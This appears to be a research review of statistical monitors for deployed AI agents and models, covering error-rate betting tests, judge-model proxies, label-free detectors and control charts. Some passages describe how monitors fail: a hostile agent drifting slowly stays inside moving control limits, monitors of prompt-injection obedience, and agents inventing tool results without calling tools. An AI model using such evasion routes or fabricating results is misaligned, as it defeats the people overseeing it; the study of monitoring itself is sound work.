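The first test used the MATH problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 26%. Another model, o3-mini, labeled each final answer by comparing it with the reference solution. A process reward model from the Qwen family scored the steps. The other two tests concerned harmful output. FineHarm contains single replies, and a model trained for the purpose scored them token by token. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored them after each turn.

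| Test | Most bad runs flagged | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | E-valuator with Ville's threshold, at low limits | single threshold |
| FineHarm | single threshold | single threshold |
| Red Teaming | E-valuator with a threshold from good runs | single threshold |

E-valuator with Ville's threshold, which did best on MATH, exceeded the false-alarm limit on Mistral's answers when the limit was 5% or 10%. Errors in the estimated ratio would be expected to cause this, and the classifiers had few good runs to learn from because only 26% of the answers were correct. In the earlier study, the likelihood ratio with a randomised form of Ville's threshold had also exceeded its limit on four of the six sets of tasks. The other three monitors kept false alarms under control throughout. Among these, conformal risk control flagged more wrong answers on MATH than the confidence-bound version,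 which flagged about as many as E-valuator.

The single threshold was faster. On MATH it flagged wrong answers about halfway through, while both forms of E-valuator flagged them much later. Part of this difference may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measure delay. They average only over the bad runs that a monitor flagged, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower than one that misses them.

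On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score flagged far fewer bad runs than E-valuator, whereas Schirmer and colleagues found the two about equal. A likely reason is that Sadhuka and colleagues used an older process reward model as the verifier. Its scores separated good runs from bad ones poorly, so the classifiers had more room to improve on them. The results on harmful output fit this explanation. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on the same kind of data, the single threshold caught nearly all harmful replies. On Red Teaming, where Llama Guard was a worse fit, E-valuator caught the most, but no monitor caught more than 80%. The explanation remains a guess, because the studies also monitored different models.

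If a verifier tends to give lower scores as a run gets longer, even when the run is going well, a single fixed threshold λ will flag long good runs too often or miss bad runs that fail early. E-valuator's separate classifiers avoid this problem. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

### Cheaper scores, and limits on missed failures

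A verifier requires running a second model at every step. Schirmer and colleagues therefore tried a score that takes almost no extra computation, the probability that the model gave to its least likely token in each step. On Mistral's answers, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using this score flagged around half of the wrong answers, compared with more than 90% for the process reward model. Flagging 30% of all runs at random would catch 30% of the bad ones, so the model's own confidence was noticeably better than chance but a poor substitute for a verifier.

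The same calibration can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on bad runs and chooses the smallest λ that lets at most a stated share of bad runs through. This may suit a shop for which a wrong refund costs $200 and a false alarm takes a few minutes of an employee's time. With this calibration, false alarms rose as expected, and rose more for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues say that E-valuator can't guarantee a limit on missed failures, but Sadhuka and colleagues say that an operator could get this guarantee by swapping the two hypotheses. The swapped test would measure evidence that a run is good and limit how often it clears a bad one. The shop could use it to hold every refund until the monitor has cleared the run, which is stricter than letting refunds through until the monitor raises an alarm.

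E-valuator's verifier scores a step after its result comes back, so it would score a refund after the money had been sent. To stop a payment, the shop would have to score the agent's request to the refund tool before carrying it out, and calibrate the monitor on scores taken at the same point.

The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer among the strongest models, and Mistral-7B, which was small when it came out. Most of the tasks also had a single right answer and took few steps. A stronger agent will fail less often, which makes bad runs harder to collect, and its mistakes may be harder for a verifier to recognise.

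### Alarms from readable rules

Chen and colleagues tested a coding agent on longer runs, and their monitor needs no verifier during use. It tracks events that the software can record, such as tool errors, repeated actions and file edits. An algorithm combines these events into rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", and looks for a rule that holds at a majority of steps in failing runs but at fewer steps in successful ones. A bettor then bets on how often the rule holds, with stakes fixed in advance.

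The experiment ran Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, on the 300 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite. From 180 runs, the algorithm learned seven rules built from ten conditions. The bettor's reference level was 78%, so she wins in the long run only if more than about 78% of steps satisfy at least one rule. With the chosen stake, each such step multiplies her wealth by 1.066 and each other step multiplies it by 0.77. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

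On the other 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and three of the 22 that would have succeeded. It saved 34% of the tokens and lost 14% of the successes, a much better trade-off than skipping tasks at random. But it missed 70% of the failures, and 22 successful runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, which could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor's main advantage is that staff can read its rules and see why it stopped a run, which they cannot learn from a judge model's score or a ratio of probabilities.

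### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

These guarantees all assume that new good runs resemble the good runs used for calibration. Chen and colleagues state that their version of the assumption rules out systematic shifts between past and future runs with the same outcome. A false-alarm limit concerns only good runs, so it still holds if the support agent begins to fail twice as often but its good runs look the same as before.

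The promised false-alarm rate can fail to hold if the good runs change. Suppose the shop upgrades its agent, and the new version checks each order twice before it pays. Its longer runs give the verifier more opportunities for a low score, so the old threshold may stop many more good runs than promised. A new tool could have the same effect if it is unfamiliar to the verifier, which then marks its use as a mistake. A new product could also have this effect if customers' questions about it take more steps to resolve. An agent that writes more confidently might instead receive high scores on bad runs, and the monitor would then miss them while keeping its false-alarm rate low.

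Gao found that ordinary variation between tasks can roughly double a monitor's false-alarm rate. His monitors read the internal state of a small Qwen model to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the result of a tool call. The test tasks differed from the calibration tasks, but the agent, monitors and software stayed the same. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20%. The monitor with the lowest rate flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, and Gao calculates that the probability of so many false alarms would have been below 0.2% if the test and calibration conditions had matched. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task and counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt, so these rates don't apply to single runs.

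Changing the agent seems to harm outcome prediction less than one might fear, at least on coding tasks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) used 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 software tasks. Cao trained a program to predict success or failure partway through a run, then applied it to models it had not been trained on. The errors were generally not large, but two stood out in every check. Even after a correction for the agents' different success rates, the predictor was overconfident by about 14 percentage points when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and by about 11 points when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. The second error is the dangerous one for a monitor, which would stop good runs more often than the stated confidence implies. On a second benchmark, the predictor made no forecasts of success for GPT-5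 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet Cao's test for persistence, so it's unclear how far either result extends.

Other monitors have not yet been tested this way. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that learns warning signs from past runs. It ranked failing runs better than a judge model in 24 settings, but the paper notes that its performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

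The shop can recalibrate after each upgrade, which takes another 98 good runs for a 10% limit with E-valuator. This is harder when a monitor is already in use, because the shop never learns how a stopped run would have ended. If it calibrates only on the runs that finished, it leaves out the good runs with the most suspicious scores, and each new threshold will be stricter than the last. To avoid this, the shop has to let a random sample of flagged runs continue, preferably with an employee approving any payment.

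## Whether a proxy can replace an undefined error measure

Risk monitors and run monitors both need labels showing which outcomes were bad. The hospital gets these from its patients' diagnoses. The shop's staff grade 20 conversations a day, and a judge model could grade the other 980. If the shop feeds the judge's grades to a betting monitor, Ville's inequality still limits false alarms, but the null hypothesis is now about how often the judge flags a reply, which may differ from how often a reply is wrong. A run monitor such as E-valuator has the same weakness if a judge model labels which calibration runs ended well.

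Researchers disagree about whether a rough proxy is enough. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that it is, because it only has to rank bad outputs above good ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* objects that methods without labels rely on assumptions that are hard to check, and uses human labels to correct the proxy.

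### How a judge's mistakes distort the error rate

Suppose the shop's judge catches a share c of the agent's errors and wrongly flags a share w of its good answers. If the true error rate is e, the judge flags

c × e + w × (1 − e)

of all answers. The table shows what happens when the judge or the agent changes.

| Situation | True error rate | Errors caught | Good answers flagged | All answers flagged |
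|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Judge becomes stricter | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Agent gets worse and judge misses more | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |

The judge could become too strict if the shop relaxed its returns policy and nobody updated the judge's instructions. It could also miss more errors if the shop launched a product that both the agent and the judge had little information about.

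The shop could bet against the hypothesis that the judge flags at most 12.5% of answers. If the judge becomes stricter, a bettor with the best stake typically reaches a wealth of 20 in about 350 conversations, so the shop gets an alarm on the first day even though the agent hasn't changed. If the agent's error rate doubles instead, the bettor loses money on average, and the monitor will probably raise no alarm while 100 more customers a day get wrong answers. Both outcomes are consistent with the monitor's guarantee, which covers only the judge's flags.

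The shop could try to recover the true rate by solving the formula for e:

e = (share flagged − w) / (c − w).

At the start, this gives (12.5 − 5)/75 = 10%, which is correct. With the same values of c and w, it gives 16% for the stricter judge and about 9% for the worse agent. The correction fails in these two cases because c or w has changed since the shop measured it.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that judge models' verdicts reflected little of a real rise in agents' errors. He gave agents simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. He could recompute what the tools should return, so he could check most runs with fixed rules instead of a judge. He then repeated the tasks, changing one detail of the agent's first tool call before it ran, such as the city in a weather query. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from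 52.4% to 74.5%. When three judge models scored the same runs by majority vote, the rate rose only from 67.2% to 69.7%. For one agent, DeepSeek-V3, the true rate rose by 32.6 percentage points, while the rate based on the judges' votes fell by 6.3.

If the judges had behaved the same way in both sets of runs, these totals would mean they flagged about 73% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones. The test was hard for the judges because their reference texts described the task (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the right temperature. The judges were also GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models. But even a strong judge would struggle to notice that a temperature belonged to the wrong city unless it could see the agent's tool calls.

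### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring lets the judge be wrong and measures how wrong it is. At each step, people label a few outputs, and the judge grades both these and a larger number that nobody has checked. The estimated risk is

η × (judge's error rate on unchecked outputs) + (human error rate on checked outputs) − η × (judge's error rate on checked outputs),

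where η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At η = 0, it uses only the human labels.

With η = 1 and the agent whose error rate has doubled, on average the judge reports 12% on both the 980 unchecked conversations and the 20 checked ones, while staff find errors in 20% of the checked ones. The estimate averages 12% + 20% − 12% = 20%, which is the true rate. For the stricter judge, it averages 17% + 10% − 17% = 10%, also correct. The judge's bias cancels because both groups of conversations come from the same source, so the judge makes the same mistakes equally often in each. This holds for any judge, even one that changes from day to day. The operator may also adjust η over time, as long as each value depends only on earlier data. The resulting monitor uses the same two bounds and tolerance as Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor and has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee.

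The judge's bias cancels only if staff label at least one conversation at every step and choose the conversations at random. If they checked complaints first, the judge could make different mistakes on those conversations than on the others, and its bias would remain in the estimate.

The judge reduces the noise in the estimate. With the shop's initial judge, the best η is about 0.6, and the standard error of one day's estimate falls from 6.7 percentage points to 5.0. Without a judge, staff would have to check about 37 conversations a day instead of 20 to get the same precision. Having the judge grade more conversations would hardly help, because most of the remaining noise comes from cases where it disagrees with the staff. Once the judge catches only 40% of errors, it reduces noise only as much as about four extra staff labels a day would. The false-alarm guarantee still holds after the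 judge gets worse, but most of the gain in detection speed is lost just when the agent has become worse.

A weak judge can even delay the alarm. The corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the confidence bound has to allow for a wider range. The judge helps only if it reduces the noise enough to make up for the wider range.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from medical exams and other public benchmarks. Each step included one question with a known answer and 15 without. The researchers began introducing harder questions at step 200, and the average risk since the start passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 when the method used only the known answers, and at about step 500 when it also used a labelling model. The table shows the average alarm step with different labelling models.

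| Labelling model | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted over time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed η, the weakest model's labels made almost no difference. The strongest model's labels, with η adjusted, cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170, which is useful but not enough to replace human graders. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays.

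### Monitoring without any labels

Sometimes labels arrive too late to help. Banks, for example, often learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. A monitor that must raise an alarm sooner has to estimate errors from the inputs and the model's behaviour.

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off and flag every input whose predicted error exceeds it. After deployment, the monitor subtracts the share of inputs wrongly flagged in the earlier data from the share it flags now. The difference estimates the share of inputs correctly flagged as errors. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become a larger share of all inputs.

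The shop's judge shows how this can fail. Initially, the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the 90% of answers that were good, or 4.5% of all answers. Subtracting these from the 12.5% flagged leaves 8%, the share of all answers that were errors the judge caught. When the judge becomes stricter, wrong flags double to 9% of all answers, which violates the assumption. The monitor still subtracts 4.5%, so it calculates 17% − 4.5% = 12.5% and may raise a false alarm. When the agent's error rate doubles instead, wrong flags fall slightly to 4%, so the assumption holds, but the monitor calculates 12% − 4.5% = 7.5% and raises no alarm.

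The label-free variant in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* makes the weaker assumption that wrong flags rise by no more than the share of inputs with a missed error. The stricter judge violates this too, because its wrong flags rise by 4.5 percentage points while missed errors are 2% of all answers. On a stream of increasingly noisy images, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* compared this variant with monitors that use labels. The risk passed the limit at step 600. The corrected monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the monitor using only human labels at about step 800, but the label-free monitor raised none during the test.

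Amoukou and colleagues found that their assumption held in about half of their tests, and most of the violations were smaller than one percentage point. When they created shifts by leaving groups out of the training data, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. They also took models trained to predict high incomes in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. On these natural shifts, only 2% of alarms were false, but the monitor missed more than half of the harmful shifts. It still detected far more of them than a monitor that averaged the predicted errors directly, which detected 1%.

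Another approach is to compare the predictions of several models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M. It uses a classifier whose last layer has a range of plausible settings, so it can draw many slightly different versions of the classifier. For each of many batches of normal data, D3M records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate on a new batch is higher than on, say, 90% of the normal ones. In a test on hospital records, D3M seldom raised an alarm in later years, when the model's accuracy had barely changed, and it detected a harmful shift towards patients of other ages.

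The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method can fail even when it does. If the plausible versions can disagree as much on the old inputs as on the new ones, the chance of detecting a harmful shift stays close to the false-alarm rate, however much data arrives. A poorly trained main model makes this more likely. With batches of only 50 inputs, D3M detected an average of 99% of harmful shifts on images of tissue and 69% on heart-disease records, where the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

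Disagreement can also cause false alarms, because models may disagree about unfamiliar inputs that the main model handles correctly. Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with Detectron, an earlier monitor based on disagreement. On the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

None of these methods can detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. A combination of proxies detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed pure concept shift, which fraudsters have a reason to cause. According to the paper, estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence also fails, because after such a shift the confidence no longer matches the true probabilities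 and the estimate is usually too high.

A judge model has an advantage here if it has information the agent lacks. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period but the agent keeps quoting the old one. The questions and replies look the same as before, so a monitor that tracks disagreement or confidence detects no change. A judge that has the new policy can mark the replies as wrong.

### Warning signs in an agent's log

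A judge must read every run, which costs money. The model's token probabilities are a cheaper signal, and the agent's log contains others. Gurram tested a monitor, first described in April 2026, that uses the signals in the log. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It takes about seven microseconds per run.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 56% to 33%. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered that share to 37%, so only about four of the 23 percentage points came from how the monitor selected answers to withhold. On three open models, the monitor's selection was no better than chance.

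These results relied on a crude text comparison to decide which answers were wrong. When Gurram applied his fixed rules to the GPT-4o-mini runs, even the small advantage disappeared. The monitor had withheld 186 answers, and in a separate run without it, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of the shortfall comes from ordinary variation between runs, but the result does not support the claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers. Earlier versions of the paper said that the monitor reduced hallucination on every agent that called tools, and Gurram has withdrawn that claim. The monitor had seemed useful when it was evaluated with text comparisons and judge models, which are themselves proxies for error.

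Tool errors were a fairly good sign of a wrong answer in the original setup, partly because the agent's instructions did not list each tool's parameters. In a replay of runs with this information added, malformed calls mostly disappeared and the monitor lost most of its value, doing worse than withholding answers at random. It then relied mainly on the rule about unsupported numbers, which had flagged list numbering and parts of dates. The monitor also could not detect the wrong city in a weather query, because such a call runs without an error.

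### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Prediction-powered monitoring corrects the judge towards the human labels, so its estimates cannot be more accurate than those labels. But people may grade the same reply differently. One supervisor may accept the agent's request for a photo of the cracked kettle lid, while another calls it bad service.

Suppose the agent asks for a photo in 8% of conversations and makes undisputed errors in another 10%. Its risk is 10% according to the lenient supervisor and 18% according to the strict one. The corrected estimate would be right on average for whichever supervisor did the grading. If the strict supervisor replaced the lenient one, the monitor would eventually raise an alarm even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed. The shop can therefore use human labels to estimate how often the agent breaks a particular rubric (a set of grading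 rules), but not to determine whether that rubric is the right one.

Agreement between graders doesn't settle that question. Three people graded 100 of Gurram's runs and agreed unanimously on 91. On the 85 runs that the fixed rules could also check, the majority grade differed from the rules 18 times. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool results, which supported the rules in 16 and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had rightly refused a request, for example to book a time that was already taken, and the graders marked this as a failure. Like the judges, they had seen only a description of the task. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because one person decided all 18 cases and Gurram had developed the rules while looking at some of the same data, but the graders clearly shared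 a mistake that measuring their agreement could not reveal.

Better records can resolve this kind of disagreement. For example, the shop can check its payment logs to see whether a refund went to the right customer, in the right amount and only once. Someone still has to check the reference data. In Gurram's benchmark, the tool calls stored as correct contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

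The shop can't tell from its records whether the agent should have asked for a photo. It has to choose a standard, as doctors did when they agreed on the Sepsis-3 criteria. The hospital's labels also follow a convention, but that one is written down, and hospitals everywhere can apply it. The shop can get some of the same benefit by writing down its own rubric. A new supervisor can regrade a sample of old conversations to see how much of a rise in risk comes from stricter grading. A fixed rubric makes this month's error rate comparable with last month's, even if a customer would have judged some conversations differently.

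### A test of proxies under real shifts

None of these studies measured how often a judge's two error rates change when a deployed agent or its customers change. Gurram's paired runs come closest, but they tested only one artificial fault, with judges that did not have the correct answers.

A more decisive experiment would follow several deployed agents through product launches, policy changes and model upgrades, and through quiet periods for comparison. Before and after each change, people would grade a random sample of conversations using a fixed rubric and the tool records, without knowing the date or the judge's grade. If 10% of answers are wrong, 500 graded conversations would contain about 50 errors. A sample that size is enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points and a wrong-flag rate of 5% to within about two. The researchers could then replay the same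 conversations through each monitor and count the false alarms and missed declines.

Measuring each change would require about 1,000 human grades, or 50 days of work at the shop's current pace. The study would also need dozens of changes at different companies, because a judge that stays accurate with a new product may still fail after a model upgrade. If the judges' error rates moved by only a few percentage points in nearly all cases, the shop could rely on its judge and have staff check it occasionally. If they often moved as much as in the examples above, the shop would need human grades every day.

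## Whether deployed systems have a stable baseline

If a monitor's null hypothesis is false even in normal operation, its false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply, and it may raise repeated alarms when nothing is wrong. For a conformal test martingale, the null hypothesis is exchangeability, which Xie considers hard to justify for deployed language models.

Vovk and colleagues would answer that the monitor is meant to report departures from exchangeability. That works if departures are rare, but an alarm carries no information if every deployment departs from exchangeability in its first week. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, and two of the studies below measured how monitors behave on supposedly normal data.

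### Alarms on every stream

The most careful measurement comes from forecasting rather than text. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored three models that predict the next 96 values of a time series. The models stay fixed, while a small second model, the adapter, learns from their recent errors and corrects their forecasts. A conformal martingale compares each new error score with the last 250 and bets on the resulting p-values. Whenever its wealth reaches 20, this triggers a period of faster learning in the adapter, and the wealth resets to 1.

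Han and Qu fixed their settings, exclusion rules and success criteria before the runs. They used five public datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic data, each with 12,922 to 52,117 time steps. Using three forecasting models and three random seeds on each dataset gave 45 runs for each of three versions of the system, or 135 in total, all on untampered data.

All 135 runs raised alarms, whereas at most about seven runs would have been expected to if the scores had been exchangeable. Each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. A change detector, the Shiryaev–Roberts total with a threshold of 10,000, also raised too many, with a median of 320 per run where between one and five would be normal.

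Two controls narrowed down the cause. When Han and Qu fed the monitor independent random scores, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm, so the monitor's construction could not explain the result. They then ran the complete system on synthetic data with a regular pattern, independent noise and no drift. All 60 runs raised alarms, the first within 67 steps. They concluded that the system's own scores break exchangeability, but they could not tell which part of the system caused this.

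A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced the alarms on synthetic data to the adapter's estimate of how large errors normally are. While this estimate is still settling, the scores rise gradually, so each looks high compared with earlier ones. When the estimate was held fixed, only one to three of 60 runs raised an alarm, but holding it fixed made no difference on the real data.

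Overlap between successive forecasts is another cause. Each score adds up the errors on 96 future values, and the next forecast covers 95 of the same values, so one surprising value raises 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect with a simulated forecaster that was exactly right apart from random noise. A textbook martingale reached a wealth of 20 in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared noise as real ones do. Overlap does not fully explain the results on real data. Scoring only one of the 96 values at a time removes the overlap, but between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still crossed the threshold, depending on how far ahead the value was.

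The alarms in the 135 runs may not all have been false, because weather and traffic do change and Han and Qu do not claim that their data were stable. But an operator could not have used the alarms either way, and responding to them did harm. During one brief disturbance in the weather data, alarms kept resetting the adapter. Its average squared error rose from 0.36 to about 3 with one forecasting model, and the adapter broke down in all six runs with the other two.

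The same mechanisms could affect text systems, though the exact numbers don't apply because chats with different customers don't share 95 of 96 parts. If a judge model regrades the whole conversation after every turn, the grades at turns nine and ten both cover the first nine turns. If the shop tracks a seven-day average, successive daily values share six days of data. A support agent that saves notes from earlier chats may also take weeks to settle after launch, as the adapter did, and its scores would drift until then.

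### Limits that stay put and limits that move

One response to a changing system is to update the baseline as the system changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and moving baselines for a group of agents that learn from one another. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than a set number of standard deviations from its average in a reference period.

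The chart tracks a number, but the agents produce text, so every agent answers the same set of questions at each time step. A neural network turns the answers into embeddings, and the distance between two agents is the difference between their average embeddings. Multidimensional scaling then gives each agent a point on a map at each time step, placed so that the distances between points match the distances between agents. Agents that give similar answers lie close together, and an agent moves when its answers change. A second map compares the whole group of points at different times and reduces the state of the system at each time to one number.

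In the simulation, five agents built on GPT-4o-mini each kept a database of answers and asked one another questions. Ten of the 50 questions, such as those about the weather, had correct answers that changed from time to time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on these ten, no better than chance, so a healthy system had to keep updating its answers.

Limits fixed during steps 100 to 300 soon produced repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. Limits recalculated from the last 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. Helm and colleagues then had one agent turn hostile at step 400, answering with a meaningless stock phrase up to 75% of the time. The moving limits detected the change when the agent reached that rate within ten steps, but when it took 800 steps, the limits shifted with it and the system stayed mostly inside them. The other agents'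 accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose its agent refunds 18% of claims on an average day, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the chart's limits are three standard deviations above and below the average of the last 30 days. A sudden jump to 30% would trigger an alarm the same day. But if the share rises by 0.05 points a day, the 30-day average lags less than one point behind it, well within the limits of about six points. After 240 days the agent refunds 30% of claims, and the chart has raised hardly more alarms than it would have without the drift. If the limits had been fixed at 12% and 24%, the typical daily share would have passed the upper limit after 120 days.

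Helm and colleagues prove that moving limits can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. They add that CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference values come from recent data. They also prove that enough hostile agents, acting slowly enough, can move the system by any amount up to a ceiling with almost no increase in alarms. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept genuine learning and detect every slow attacker.

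The proofs assume that normal measurements are independent and come from one distribution, which Helm and colleagues admit is untrue even in their simulation. They also computed the maps from all time steps together, so a live monitor would have to work somewhat differently. The conjecture seems most plausible for monitors that see only the agents' answers. An operator who kept a set of correct answers up to date could use a fixed limit on the error rate to detect the decline in accuracy without raising an alarm when the agents learn.

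Another option is to keep a reference copy that does not adapt. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adapter corrected for it within 96 steps, so monitoring the adapter's errors did not reveal it. The uncorrected model's scores stayed at least 14 times their normal level for 2,000 steps. A change detector on those scores raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, compared with none on the adapter's errors and none on unchanged data.

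### Conversations that deteriorate on their own

A long conversation may lack a baseline even if the model never learns anything new. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three language models 100-turn dialogues that required tracking something, such as the stock in several warehouses. A program computed the right answer at every turn. The questions stayed equally difficult in two of the five types of dialogue. In the other three, they became harder, or harder and then easier again, at set turns.

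The dialogues of constant difficulty were meant to show normal behaviour. Şenol used them to set the thresholds of standard detectors such as CUSUM, so that at most 5% of them would trigger an alarm. But accuracy fell sharply in these dialogues too. Across all dialogues, it dropped from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Most detector configurations that tracked accuracy had no threshold that met the 5% limit. Detectors that tracked other measures, such as the agreement between repeated answers, caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

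Those other measures hardly reflected the collapse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong count can reason from it consistently. A monitor that looked for increasingly erratic replies would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Replacing the transcript with a correct summary of the current state removed the collapse and kept accuracy on easy questions above 80%, but detection remained poor. A CUSUM on accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught six of 18 scheduled changes for one of the other two models and one of 18 for the second. It missed so many partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. When Şenol removed this delay in a later check, CUSUM caught 14 and 15 of the 18 changes for the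 two models, but it also raised false alarms in three and two of the 12 dialogues without a change.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report more stable conversations. They had three open models play customers in simulated shopping and flight-booking chats, and measured how far each model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 at every turn. The distance stayed within a fairly narrow band. To test whether something pulls it back, they fitted the line

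change in distance = a + b × current distance.

When b is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance settles around −a/b. This level was 20.4 for the smallest Llama model, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6.

This is weak evidence for a restoring force, because b also comes out negative when a series fluctuates at random around a constant. The chats Dongre and colleagues studied were also short, at about ten turns, and a steady distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't show that the answers are right. The two studies may agree, since Şenol's dialogues also settled after turn 20, at about 10% accuracy. A monitor with a baseline taken from those later turns would have classified the model as stable despite its low accuracy.

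The models Şenol tested are well behind the current best, and he notes that the questions were too easy to test a stronger open model. Newer models may stay accurate for longer. The shop can check by plotting its error rate against the turn number.

### Choosing a larger unit

The shop can avoid this problem by comparing conversations with one another instead of comparing each one with its own beginning. If replies at turn 30 are usually worse than replies at turn 5, the shop can compare this week's replies at turn 30 with last month's, so that the baseline includes the usual decline.

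Pooling conversations also provides the data that a single one lacks. Suppose accuracy is normally p₀ and falls to p₁. A monitor averages the last W turns of m dialogues, which gives mW answers. If the answers are independent, a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the fall 80% of the time only if

p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW).

The first term in the numerator keeps false alarms rare, and the second provides the power. The table shows the smallest detectable fall, in percentage points, from 80% accuracy with W = 20. The middle column divides the 5% among 67 successive looks, and the last column gives the result of Şenol's simulations with the detectors he used.

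| Dialogues pooled | One look | 67 looks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 38 | about 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | about 20 |
| 18 | 5 | 9 | about 10 |

The scheduled changes in the dialogues lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, too little for a monitor of one conversation to detect reliably. A monitor that pools conversations could not identify a particular failing chat, because pooling discards that information.

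A larger unit also means fewer observations. The forecasting scores stop overlapping if the monitor uses only every 96th score, but with hourly data that leaves one score every four days. Even then, the scores may still depend on one another. When Han and colleagues used only every 96th score in the running system, the number of normal runs with alarms fell from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, but exchangeable scores would give about two. The shop's sessions could also remain dependent on one another.

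### Testing the next observation given the past

Another remedy is to make dependence part of the null hypothesis. Angry messages, for example, come in clusters because refused refunds provoke them, which violates exchangeability. A null hypothesis that gives the probability of an angry message after each kind of reply allows for these clusters. Xie proposed monitoring for changes in such conditional probabilities, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bet on such changes.

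Suppose the shop's model gives a 5% chance of an angry message after a refund, and the bettor suspects 15%. She multiplies her wealth by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after an angry message and by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89 after any other. If the model is right, the expected factor is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.89 = 1. If she is right, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 43 refunds. She can place a different bet after a refusal. The guarantee holds even if the data are not exchangeable and the process changes over time.

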